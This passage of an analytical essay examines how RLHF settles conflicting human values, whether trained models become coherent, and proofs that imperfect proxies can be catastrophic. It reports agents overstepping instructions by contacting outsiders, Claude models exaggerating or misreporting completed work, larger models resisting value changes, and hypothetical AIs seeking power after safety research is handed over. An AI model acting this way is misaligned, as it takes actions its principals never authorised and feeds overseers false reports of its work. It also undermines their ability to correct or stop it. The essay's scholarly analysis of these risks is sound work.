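In practice, every AI is built with some assumptions. RLHF relies on the assumption that people choose better answers more often than worse ones, which rules out the interpretation that the patient always picks what she values least. People also judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that humans share assumptions about what counts as rational, and they hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for an AI.

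However, people disagree about the assumptions in the cases that matter for incoherent values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect what people report about their own values. Whoever supplies the assumptions will therefore settle some conflicts according to their own culture or how they happened to ask the questions.

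The theorem applies even when values are coherent, since a perfectly rational patient's choices also fit both readings. But if everyone were consistent and competent, developers could safely rely on the simple assumption that people choose what they want, because it would be correct.

### Whose disagreement counts

Developers have to make assumptions whenever raters disagree. Standard RLHF assumes that disagreement is noise around a true answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings express stable preferences, some express preferences formed while answering, and some express no preference. Researchers don't yet have tools to tell which kind a given rating is.

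*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on who the raters are, what rating scale they use and how developers handle their disagreements. The rating scale is the clearest case of arbitrariness, because the number of points on it has no bearing on whether a chatbot should be frank with patients.

The choice of raters is harder to classify. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting raters was how far they agreed with its own researchers. OpenAI chose this criterion deliberately, perhaps to find raters who understood the task, but on questions of value it also favours people who share the researchers' opinions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the more general point that training on pooled ratings from unrepresentative contractors optimizes "an implicit aggregation rule,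 not society's preferences".

Pooling people's ratings can distort the result of training even if the raters are representative. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF on pooled ratings departs from the average of people's individual choices, and that the size of the gap depends on how much their preferences vary.

Training methods that account for disagreement still rely on assumptions about what it means. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains separate reward models for different countries and starts from a global model's scores. When a country's raters reject an answer that the global model strongly prefers, the method reduces the influence of that rating, because larger disagreements are assumed more likely to be mistakes. That may well be true on average, but the method also gives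 the least weight to a country's opinions where they differ most from everyone else's.

Another approach gives each answer an average score and a measure of how much people's scores vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't determine both, so it adds rough quality labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's patient, the missing information has to come from something other than the raters' choices, in this case from another AI.

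### How deployed models settle conflicts

Developers also try to settle conflicts in writing, using a model specification, a document that sets out the principles a model should follow and guides its training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where these principles conflict. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then had language models write requests that set two of these values against each other. In one, a user preparing to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs.

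Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and the researchers used a language model to rate how strongly each answer favoured each value. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the about 300,000 requests. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's Gemini stressed emotional depth, and the models from OpenAI and xAI favoured efficiency.

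Some of these differences may be intentional, so the comparison between companies is weak evidence of arbitrariness. The disagreements among five OpenAI models are stronger evidence, because OpenAI trained them all to follow the same published specification. All five broke the specification in 9.7% of the cases where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they answered similarly. If the specification were clear, more varied answers should make it more likely that at least one complied. Zhang and colleagues trace many of the failures to contradictions or vague wording in the specification. For instance, it required models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid causing harm. When someone asked for risky information that might have a legitimate research use, a model could break the first principle by refusing or the second by answering.

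The researchers designed the requests to provoke conflicts, so these percentages don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. The three language models that judged compliance agreed only about 70% of the time. The study doesn't identify what determines a model's answer when the specification contradicts itself, but it does show that training can still determine much that a written settlement leaves open.

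A more recent test, *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026), asked AI agents to summarize and log a company's internal documents. Half of the 128 invented cases contained evidence of wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicine. The agents had tools to send emails and to export, alter or delete files, so they could go beyond their instructions, for instance by alerting a regulator.

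OpenAI's GPT-5-mini overstepped in 0.3% of runs and Google's Gemini-2.5-flash-lite in 27.5%. Four open-source models overstepped in 43 to 48% of runs, but in different ways. Google's Gemma-3-12B contacted outsiders in 26% of its runs, while Qwen-Coder-32B did so in 6%. Not all of this reflects a conflict of values, because across all the models, 19% of runs overstepped where the documents contained no wrongdoing, compared with 47.5% where the documents did.

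Keluskar and colleagues attribute the GPT-5 models' low rates to explicit training that ranks the deployer's instructions above other inputs. If they are right, developers can settle a conflict deliberately and have the result hold. That counts against the claim that training settles conflicts by accident, although the developers had to anticipate this conflict first.

The whistleblowing, by contrast, looks more like a side effect. Keluskar and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma stripped of the internal feature that makes it refuse harmful requests. In cases involving wrongdoing, this version contacted outsiders 84% less often. The same kind of change in Qwen-Coder reduced outside contact by 31% but increased overall overstepping by 22%. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests thus seems to affect whether it reports its employer, and the effect varies by model.

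### Choosing among options that people favour

An arbitrary settlement may still be harmless. In the cycle over frankness, whichever answer wins, a third of the raters get their first choice, a third get their second and a third get their last, so drawing lots would be no worse. If every arbitrary settlement were like this, training would be choosing among outcomes that many people want, and it would be strange to call the result a catastrophe.

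But the method does not guarantee a reasonable winner. Suppose a fourth answer, D, gives the same frank estimate as A in a rambling, repetitive way, and everyone ranks it just below A. If raters compare only D with B, B with C, and C with A, two thirds will prefer the first answer in each pair. The reward model therefore puts D at the top and A at the bottom, and it predicts that 89% of people prefer the rambling version to the clear one, although nobody does. With a uniform reference model and $\tau = 0.1$, the chatbot gives the rambling answer 99.9% of the time.

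Another round of comparisons could make things worse. A slightly worse referral would still beat D, a slightly worse comforting answer would beat that referral, and an even more rambling estimate would beat that comforting answer. A two-thirds majority supports each step, yet everyone would prefer the original version of the winning answer.

This requires an unlucky set of comparisons. A single direct comparison of A with D would reveal the mistake, and a real reward model would probably have learned from other prompts that people dislike rambling. The danger is greater for flaws in answers that raters seldom compare with better ones. So training often does choose among options people favour, but this depends on the comparisons covering the possible answers well, and a cycle makes gaps in that coverage more damaging.

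It also matters whether the same people keep losing. If independent accidents settled a hundred conflicts, each of the three groups would probably win some and lose some. But a developer that hires its raters in one place, or discounts unusual opinions everywhere, pushes all hundred settlements in the same direction. People it never asked could then lose on frankness with patients, on religion and on how to raise children. The developer might not notice, because the reward model would fit the ratings it collected well.

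## Whether an AI trained on inconsistent feedback becomes consistent itself

When training settles conflicts between people's values, those who repeatedly lose out are harmed most if the AI applies the settlements every time. An inconsistent AI, such as a chatbot that is frank with one patient and evasive with the next, would at least spread the losses around. The worst scenario in the higher-risk view therefore requires an AI that consistently pursues its settlements, while the boldest argument for lower risk requires one that inherits and keeps the contradictions of the people who trained it.

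The mathematics of RLHF doesn't determine whether inconsistent feedback produces a consistent chatbot. Training pushes a chatbot towards the top-scoring answer to each prompt, even if raters' comparisons contradicted each other, but the rankings for different prompts can conflict. A chatbot might always be frank with a patient who asks how long she will live, and always evasive with a daughter who asks the same about her mother, because raters happened to compare different answers in the two cases.

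"Consistent" can also mean several things. An AI can give the same answer every time and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Or it can rank outcomes without such cycles but never act on the ranking. Researchers have measured these kinds of consistency separately, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

### The hot mess hypothesis

*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Many fears about AI assume the opposite, that a more intelligent system will pursue one goal more single-mindedly. Sohl-Dickstein observed that people seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they constantly sabotage their own plans.

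Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning, without telling them his hypothesis. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well one can explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed goal. (These roles add up to 15, so one person must have taken two.) Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

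Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment and lists several weaknesses. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. They may also have judged clever creatures incoherent because they couldn't follow the creatures' plans. A crow might be as consistent as a sea anemone, but we understand fewer of its actions. The trend might also reverse in systems intelligent enough to notice and remove their own inconsistencies.

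Even if the hypothesis is right, a less coherent agent can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rose from 10 to 100 while that fraction fell from a half to a fifth, effective capability would still rise from 5 to 20.

### Scattered errors and steady errors

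A team that included Sohl-Dickstein later measured the behaviour of AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. The measure of interest is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

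$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose a model repairs software, and a test shows whether each repair works. If we count a failure as an error of 1, a model that fails every time has only bias, so its error-incoherence is zero. A model that fails half the time has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 50%. A model that fails one time in ten has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 90%. A very good model can therefore have high error-incoherence if its rare mistakes follow no pattern.

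Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Hard questions take longer, so the team also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were much more scattered. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time the team asked it a question about being disconnected.

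In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the errors of larger models were more coherent than those of smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, however, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

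Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This favours the lower-risk view, but the tasks they tested had correct answers, and the team believes the models' training objectives matched what people wanted on those tasks. Where an objective is badly specified, they worry that bias would dominate as models improve. Feedback from people with conflicting values is such a case, and perhaps a worse one, because when majority preferences form a cycle, there is no correct answer against which to measure bias. A network that learns its goal before it learns to pursue it consistently may learn a wrong goal just as quickly as a right one.

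### Preferences that nobody chose

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of growing consistency. The researchers asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent.

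They then fitted a score to each outcome. In their model the score varies from one occasion to the next, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

The function $\Phi$ has the same role as the sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry model. If the two means are 1 apart and each variance is a half, the AI chooses the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues count an AI's preferences as coherent if scores fitted to some of its choices correctly predict its other choices.

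More capable models made more predictable choices and had fewer cycles in their preferences. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also valued gambles more closely in line with the odds. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

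Some of these preferences are disturbing. The preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o equated one Japanese life with about ten American lives and ranked the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright. Any developer or rater is unlikely to have wanted these exchange rates. They match the higher-risk view's prediction of a fairly consistent ranking that settles moral questions in ways few people would defend.

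Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their values, although the researchers say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models tended to reject gaining power by force. The researchers also retrained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias in new scenarios.

As models grew larger, their preferences became more alike, even when different companies had built them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping text. If so, much of what models prefer may come from that text rather than from raters' comparisons, and contradictions among raters may matter less than either side of the debate assumes.

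### How well the preferences hold up

These preferences survived translation into seven languages, rewording and added irrelevant text. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger change by having five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all.

The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving lives generally ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Exchange rates between outcomes also varied, and for the median pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world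 regions, but it did so for none of them when writing a news article or a Reddit post.

Trhlik and colleagues don't establish whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what readers of each kind of text would expect. Either way, an exchange rate measured in one setting poorly predicts the rate in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least. This fits the hot mess hypothesis better than it fits a steady rise in consistency, though five models are too few to show a trend.

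Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, retested the preferences in another way. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each. Models then chose between each of the seven versions, counting the original, and 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. On average, models did this across all seven versions in only about 60% of cases, although they almost always picked the better version when comparing two versions directly.

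| Model | Series in the right order, without reasoning | Series in the right order, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Consistency didn't clearly rise with capability. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 60%. Letting a model reason helped in every case but one. Hägele and colleagues also found that giving most models a larger allowance for reasoning slightly reduced the scatter in their errors. Errors became more scattered when a model reasoned for unusually long on a particular question, which may be a sign that it was failing to solve it.

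The test is harsh because a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, though the choices mostly moved in the right direction and a curve that never dips fitted them closely. But it is also lenient, because a model that always chose the other outcome would pass. Opus 4.6's choices changed little from one version to the next, which may explain part of its high score.

Ajayi and colleagues also found less consistency on religion and personal freedom than on life and species. They suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in the texts they learned from, much as Heylighen expects. The evidence for this is thin. They used only one series about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, and these topics differ in other ways besides how much people disagree about them.

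Contradictions can enter training even when no people disagree. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which language models acting as judges had preferences that no single ranking could represent. The judges ranked other systems differently depending on which system was the baseline for comparison. Developers who replace human judges with AI ones therefore can't assume that the feedback will be consistent.

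A consistent ranking also matters less if the model doesn't act on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, and the fitted scores predicted about 94% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

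Judges who didn't know about the promises preferred the work done for high-ranked outcomes 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt appealed to the models to work hard, judges preferred the result 77% of the time, so the models could have done better. Consequences did affect their work, since they wrote worse when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful than when the prompt named no sponsor.

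This weakens the case for treating GPT-4o's exchange rates as goals that a model would pursue. But a preference could affect more than writing quality, and an AI that had to choose whom to rescue might follow its ranking. So far the models appear to have a fairly stable broad ranking but unstable exchange rates, and there is little sign that they work harder for what they rank highly.

### What contradictory feedback contributes

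None of these experiments varied how contradictory the feedback was. The models also differed in size, training text, methods and raters, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of inconsistent raters. A researcher could isolate it by training some copies of a model on comparisons from raters who share a ranking, and other copies on the same number of comparisons from raters whose rankings conflict. She could then test whether each copy's preferences form cycles, change between contexts and guide its actions.

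The experiment that taught Gemma cyclic colour preferences comes close to testing whether inconsistent feedback produces a consistent model. Gemma named green every time, so its answer was consistent even though the feedback was contradictory. But the experiment covered only one question, so it doesn't show whether a model would resolve many related conflicts in compatible ways.

In Ajayi and colleagues' tests of GLM-4.5 models, the version trained only to predict text put 10% of the series in the right order, compared with 79.5% for the version with further training. Further training may therefore make preferences more consistent, even though it uses feedback from people who disagree. But the researchers inferred the first version's preferences from its internal probabilities rather than from repeated answers, and this may have exposed small dips that repeated answers would hide.

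The most likely result may be an AI that is consistent within a familiar kind of situation but less consistent across different kinds. Training rewards answering a given question the same way each time, but raters seldom compare answers to very different questions, so they have little chance to notice when those answers conflict.

### Harm without a consistent goal

Even if an AI inherits our contradictions, the lower-risk argument still needs a reason to think this makes it safe. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) gives reasons for doubt, based on one researcher's experience at this AI safety organization, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. The models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When asked to reproduce a published experiment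 and extend it, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without saying so. When the researcher asked such a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

Redwood Research's post attributes this to a jumble of habits that did well in training, rather than to a coherent goal or deliberate sabotage. It mainly blames poor grading, since graders who can't check difficult work properly reward work that looks good. It still calls the problem "existentially catastrophic if not solved", for several reasons. Companies may soon hand most research on AI safety to such systems, which could do it badly while appearing to do it well. More capable models might seek the appearance of success over longer periods and eventually take control to secure it, as Cotra's Alex might. The same faults in grading might also produce models that deliberately behave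 well to gain power later.

The post rests largely on personal experience, and its author admits to using AI in ways that make these problems more common. The author gives about a 70% chance that this exact behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, but expects something similar to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work is. Like Cotra's argument, the post is more about poor checking than incoherent values.

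It does show how an AI without a consistent goal could still keep erring in the same direction. If a hundred separate habits each make its work look a little better than it is, together they amount to a steady bias. Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence, unlike a hidden goal, to be obvious at every stage of development. But in the Redwood researcher's experience, work often seemed to be going well and only later turned out to have gone much worse.

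Running many copies of a model could make such a bias more prominent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers but the bias stayed the same. A company that lets fifty copies vote on each decision would remove much of the random variation but keep any error that all the copies share. Companies have commercial reasons to do this, because erratic systems are hard to sell. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging works less well for actions in the world, because an AI often can't undo a step and try again.

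An AI might also be dangerous without being able to predict that it will be. For example, a system might be helpful while people supervise it but seek power once they have handed safety research over to it. If it has never been in that situation, it may not know what it would do. After the handover, it could pursue one goal steadily, even though it hadn't done so all along.

An AI that is uncertain about its future aims can still have a reason to gather resources, just as someone who doesn't know what she will want in ten years has a reason to save money. This weakens the objection that such an AI would have no reason to deceive anyone beforehand. Poor self-knowledge also wouldn't necessarily make the AI too weak to do much damage, since it could still be excellent at hacking or persuasion.

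A stronger objection is that developers would more easily catch a dangerous tendency the AI isn't aware of, since the AI would do less to hide it. But questioning the AI or reading its reasoning might reveal nothing, so developers would have to find the situation that triggers the tendency by testing. Capable systems may also learn a lot about themselves by reflection, which would make it uncommon for one to be unaware of such a tendency.

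The higher-risk argument can therefore hold with less consistency than its third premise seems to require. To cause extinction or seize control, an AI might only have to act consistently in one situation, for as long as the attempt takes. Keeping to one trade-off between liberty and equality for generations would require much more consistency, and the exchange rates that Trhlik and colleagues measured differed even between a school essay and a Reddit post.

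## How much a wrong settlement would cost

An AI that gives liberty slightly too much weight against equality might leave people with a slightly worse world. Or it might sacrifice equality for liberty as far as possible and leave them with almost nothing they care about. The argument that incoherent values raise the risk of catastrophe depends on something like the second outcome. Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile supports that outcome, while Grace's comparison of values with faces suggests that small errors are survivable. Several researchers have tried to make progress on this question with proofs.

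### One wrong rating

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train an AI until its values resemble human values closely enough, and then let it optimize the world. Humans give a state of the world $x$ the value $f(x)$, and the AI gives it the value $g(x)$. The researchers can't make $g$ equal to $f$, but they can limit how much the two differ.

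An optimizer, in their definition, starts with a probability for each state and shifts these probabilities according to $g$ and to its optimizing power $k$. At $k=0$ it changes nothing. More power never lowers the expected value of $g$, and as $k$ grows without limit, all the probability moves to states where $g$ is at or near its maximum. One example is

$$\Omega_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

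where $p$ is the starting distribution. This is the same formula as the solution for RLHF with a KL penalty, with the reference model as the starting point and $k = 1/\tau$.

The AI's values are *catastrophic* for people if unlimited optimizing power reduces the expected value of $f$ to its lowest possible level, for every starting distribution and every optimizer. A weaker version requires only that human value ends up no higher than some level $\eta$.

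In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction, and two trains are approaching. People want both trains to go straight. A needless turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

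The AI is right about three outcomes out of four. To see what happens as it gets stronger, suppose that a crash initially has a 1% chance and each of the other outcomes 33%. With the formula above, these invented figures give the following results:

| Optimizing power ($k$) | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | over 99% | 0.001 |

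At $k=10$ the AI looks like an improvement because it has made needless turns less common. A railway that judged the AI by average results at that level would then make it stronger.

Cross and colleagues prove two theorems about worlds with a finite number of states, each valued from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. If people don't regard any state as perfect, and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows even one wrong rating. In the proof, the AI rates the worst state 1. No other state scores as high, so every optimizer ends up there. Twenty on-off switches have about a million possible settings, so a test would have to guarantee an error rate below about one in a million, which means no errors at all.

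If people do regard some states as perfect, the AI has more room for error. As long as people's ratings take at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when the permitted error rate is at least

$$\frac{\text{number of perfect states} + 1}{\text{number of all states}}$$

If the AI correctly rates a perfect state as 1, that state ties for first place in its ranking, so some optimizer could choose it. The AI is therefore catastrophic under every optimizer only if it misjudges every perfect state and overrates a terrible one.

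This margin gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 states are perfect and the AI makes a single mistake, rating the worst state as 1. It is then indifferent between 201 states. An optimizer that starts with equal probabilities ends up in the worst state only once in 201 times, but another optimizer might always end up there. The margin also depends on the AI being unable to rate anything above 1. If it could rate the worst state as 1.1, one mistake would again be enough to make it choose that state, and the reward models used in RLHF normally have no such ceiling.

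In a second version of the model, states vary continuously and the test ignores small errors. Catastrophic proxies then always exist, however strict the test is. The AI can agree with people almost everywhere but give high ratings in a narrow region around the worst state. Perfect states don't prevent this, because the AI can rate all of them slightly below 1 and still pass the test.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist. They say the proxy with the spike is not particularly natural, and they expect that under a strong test the most natural proxies would serve people well. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy.

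Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and argue that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will usually cause a catastrophe. A robot with random controls falls over, doing no good and little harm. But a superintelligent robot that understands the world and pursues a random objective may rearrange everything into a state that people would find worthless. They count performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between those two outcomes.

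One paper proves that, under certain conditions, a capable enough AI causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the AI's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces a valuable outcome. The result is meant for settings where almost all possible outcomes are nearly worthless to people. That assumption matters a great deal, and people whose main concern is to prevent suffering might reject it, since a lifeless world contains no suffering.

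### Wrong trade-offs and missing values

A settlement is a trade-off, so a bad one would probably give something the wrong weight rather than mistake a crash for a success. One example is the exchange rate between Japanese and American lives that Mazeika and colleagues measured in GPT-4o. Cross and colleagues also cover this case, with an AI that cares about every attribute of the world that people care about and always wants more of each, but may exchange one for another at a different rate than people would. It wastes nothing, so it ends up in a state where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If people value even one of these states at $\eta$ or less, some AI of this kind will choose it. For instance, an AI running a restaurant might care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still serve as many awful meals as its budget allows.

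How much people lose depends heavily on which outcomes are feasible. Suppose that people value liberty $a$ and equality $b$ according to $2a+b$, while an AI maximizes $a+2b$. If the feasible combinations satisfy $a^2+b^2 \leq 100$, with neither below zero, the AI chooses about 4.5 units of liberty and 8.9 of equality. This is worth 17.9 to people, or 80% of the best they could get. If the limit is instead $a+b \leq 10$, the AI, with the same weights, chooses no liberty and 10 units of equality, which is worth 10 to people, or half of the best they could get.

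An AI can do more damage if its objective entirely omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that if optimization converges, every omitted attribute falls to its minimum, because the AI can always use the resources freed by reducing it to get a little more of something the objective includes.

They illustrate this with a platform scored on advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. People care about the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the platform starts with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 6, a total of 18. An AI that counts only revenue and engagement could first bring all four scores to 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. It would then keep raising revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two. If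 scores can't fall below zero, it would end with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for diversity and well-being, a total of about 14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which such an AI eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, however low. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do that much harm.

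In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted attribute may already be close to its minimum. Suppose that people care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and value their sum. Neither can be negative, and the world's resources allow only combinations where $2^x+2^y \leq 20$. An AI that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worse for people than starting with 3 units of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes all values that put a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can obviously fail people who have such values.

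Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and people prefer today's world to every feasible world in which that attribute is at its minimum. If so, optimization must leave people worse off than they are now, because it eventually minimizes all omitted attributes. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers might accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for more of them, but it would rather stay as it is than publish any number of papers that don't matter at all.

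This version of the argument applies well to incoherent values. Neth points out that people don't have to rank every state. Their ranking doesn't have to be consistent everywhere either, because the argument only compares today's world with worlds that lack the omitted attribute. The flat-hunter may prefer the first flat to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, and still prefer any of them to sleeping on the street.

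The result concerns the long run, and Neth can't say how soon people would start to lose. It also applies only to an AI that ignores an attribute completely. If Grace is right about faces, an AI that learns from many examples will rarely do that. An AI is more likely to ignore something hard to measure, such as a community's well-being, when its training relies on what developers can measure.

People may also be able to limit their losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep gaining by revising the AI's objective as they go, provided the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Neth objects that to choose the right revisions, people would have to measure the things they left out of the objective because they couldn't measure them. He suggests they could instead stop the AI whenever things seem to be getting worse, although they might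 notice too late, or the AI might not let them.

### Whose values count

These proofs start from a single function for what people value. If people disagree, someone has to decide how to combine their values, and this choice can make the target larger or smaller, as with the office temperatures.

Consider an invented world with 1,000 states and three groups of people, each of which rates 200 states as perfect. The groups' judgements are independent, so knowing what one group thinks of a state tells you nothing about what the others think. The formula for worlds with perfect states gives very different thresholds:

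| A state counts as perfect if | Perfect states | Error rate at which a catastrophic proxy can pass |
|---|---|---|
| one particular group rates it perfect | 200 | 0.201 |
| any of the three groups does | about 488 | 0.489 |
| at least two groups do | about 104 | 0.105 |
| all three groups do | about 8 | 0.009 |

Disagreement therefore more than doubles the permitted error rate on one reading and cuts it by over 95% on another. If the groups agreed completely, the rate would be 0.201 in every row. If no two groups agreed on any perfect state, it would be 0.601 under the "any" rule and 0.001 under the "all" rule. These rates show whether disagreement raises or lowers the permitted error rate on each reading, but none of them is a safety margin, for the same reasons that apply to the theorem itself.

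Fewer states also count as disasters under the "any" rule. It rates a state as highly as its keenest supporters do, so the worst states are the ones that nobody likes. If a state is instead rated only as highly as its harshest critics rate it, it can be among the worst because it ruins a single group. Part of the apparent gain in safety under the "any" rule comes from no longer counting that group's ruin as a catastrophe.

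The right rule depends on the catastrophe. For extinction, the "any" rule is clearly wrong, since a small group that considers an empty world ideal would make extinction count as perfect. Requiring broad agreement is more sensible, and the requirement is easy to meet here because people only have to agree that a future with survivors is better than one without.

The "any" rule fits loss of control better, at least if we take the definition literally. Humans keep control as long as some of them can still correct the AI, so people who disagree about who should correct it have more than one way to avoid the catastrophe. But those left without any say may have gained nothing, since a rival's AI could treat them as badly as an AI that nobody controls.

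Neither rule is a good test for the loss of most of what people value. Under the "any" rule, a future in which one group gets everything and the other two get nothing would be acceptable, while under the "all" rule every ordinary compromise is a failure. A better test is whether each group keeps most of what it values. If each group independently finds 800 of the 1,000 states acceptable by this test, all three accept about 512, and the threshold is 0.513. If each accepts only 400, all three accept about 64, and the threshold falls to 0.065. Each group's tolerance may therefore matter more than the amount of disagreement between groups.

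### Agreement that ends at the extremes

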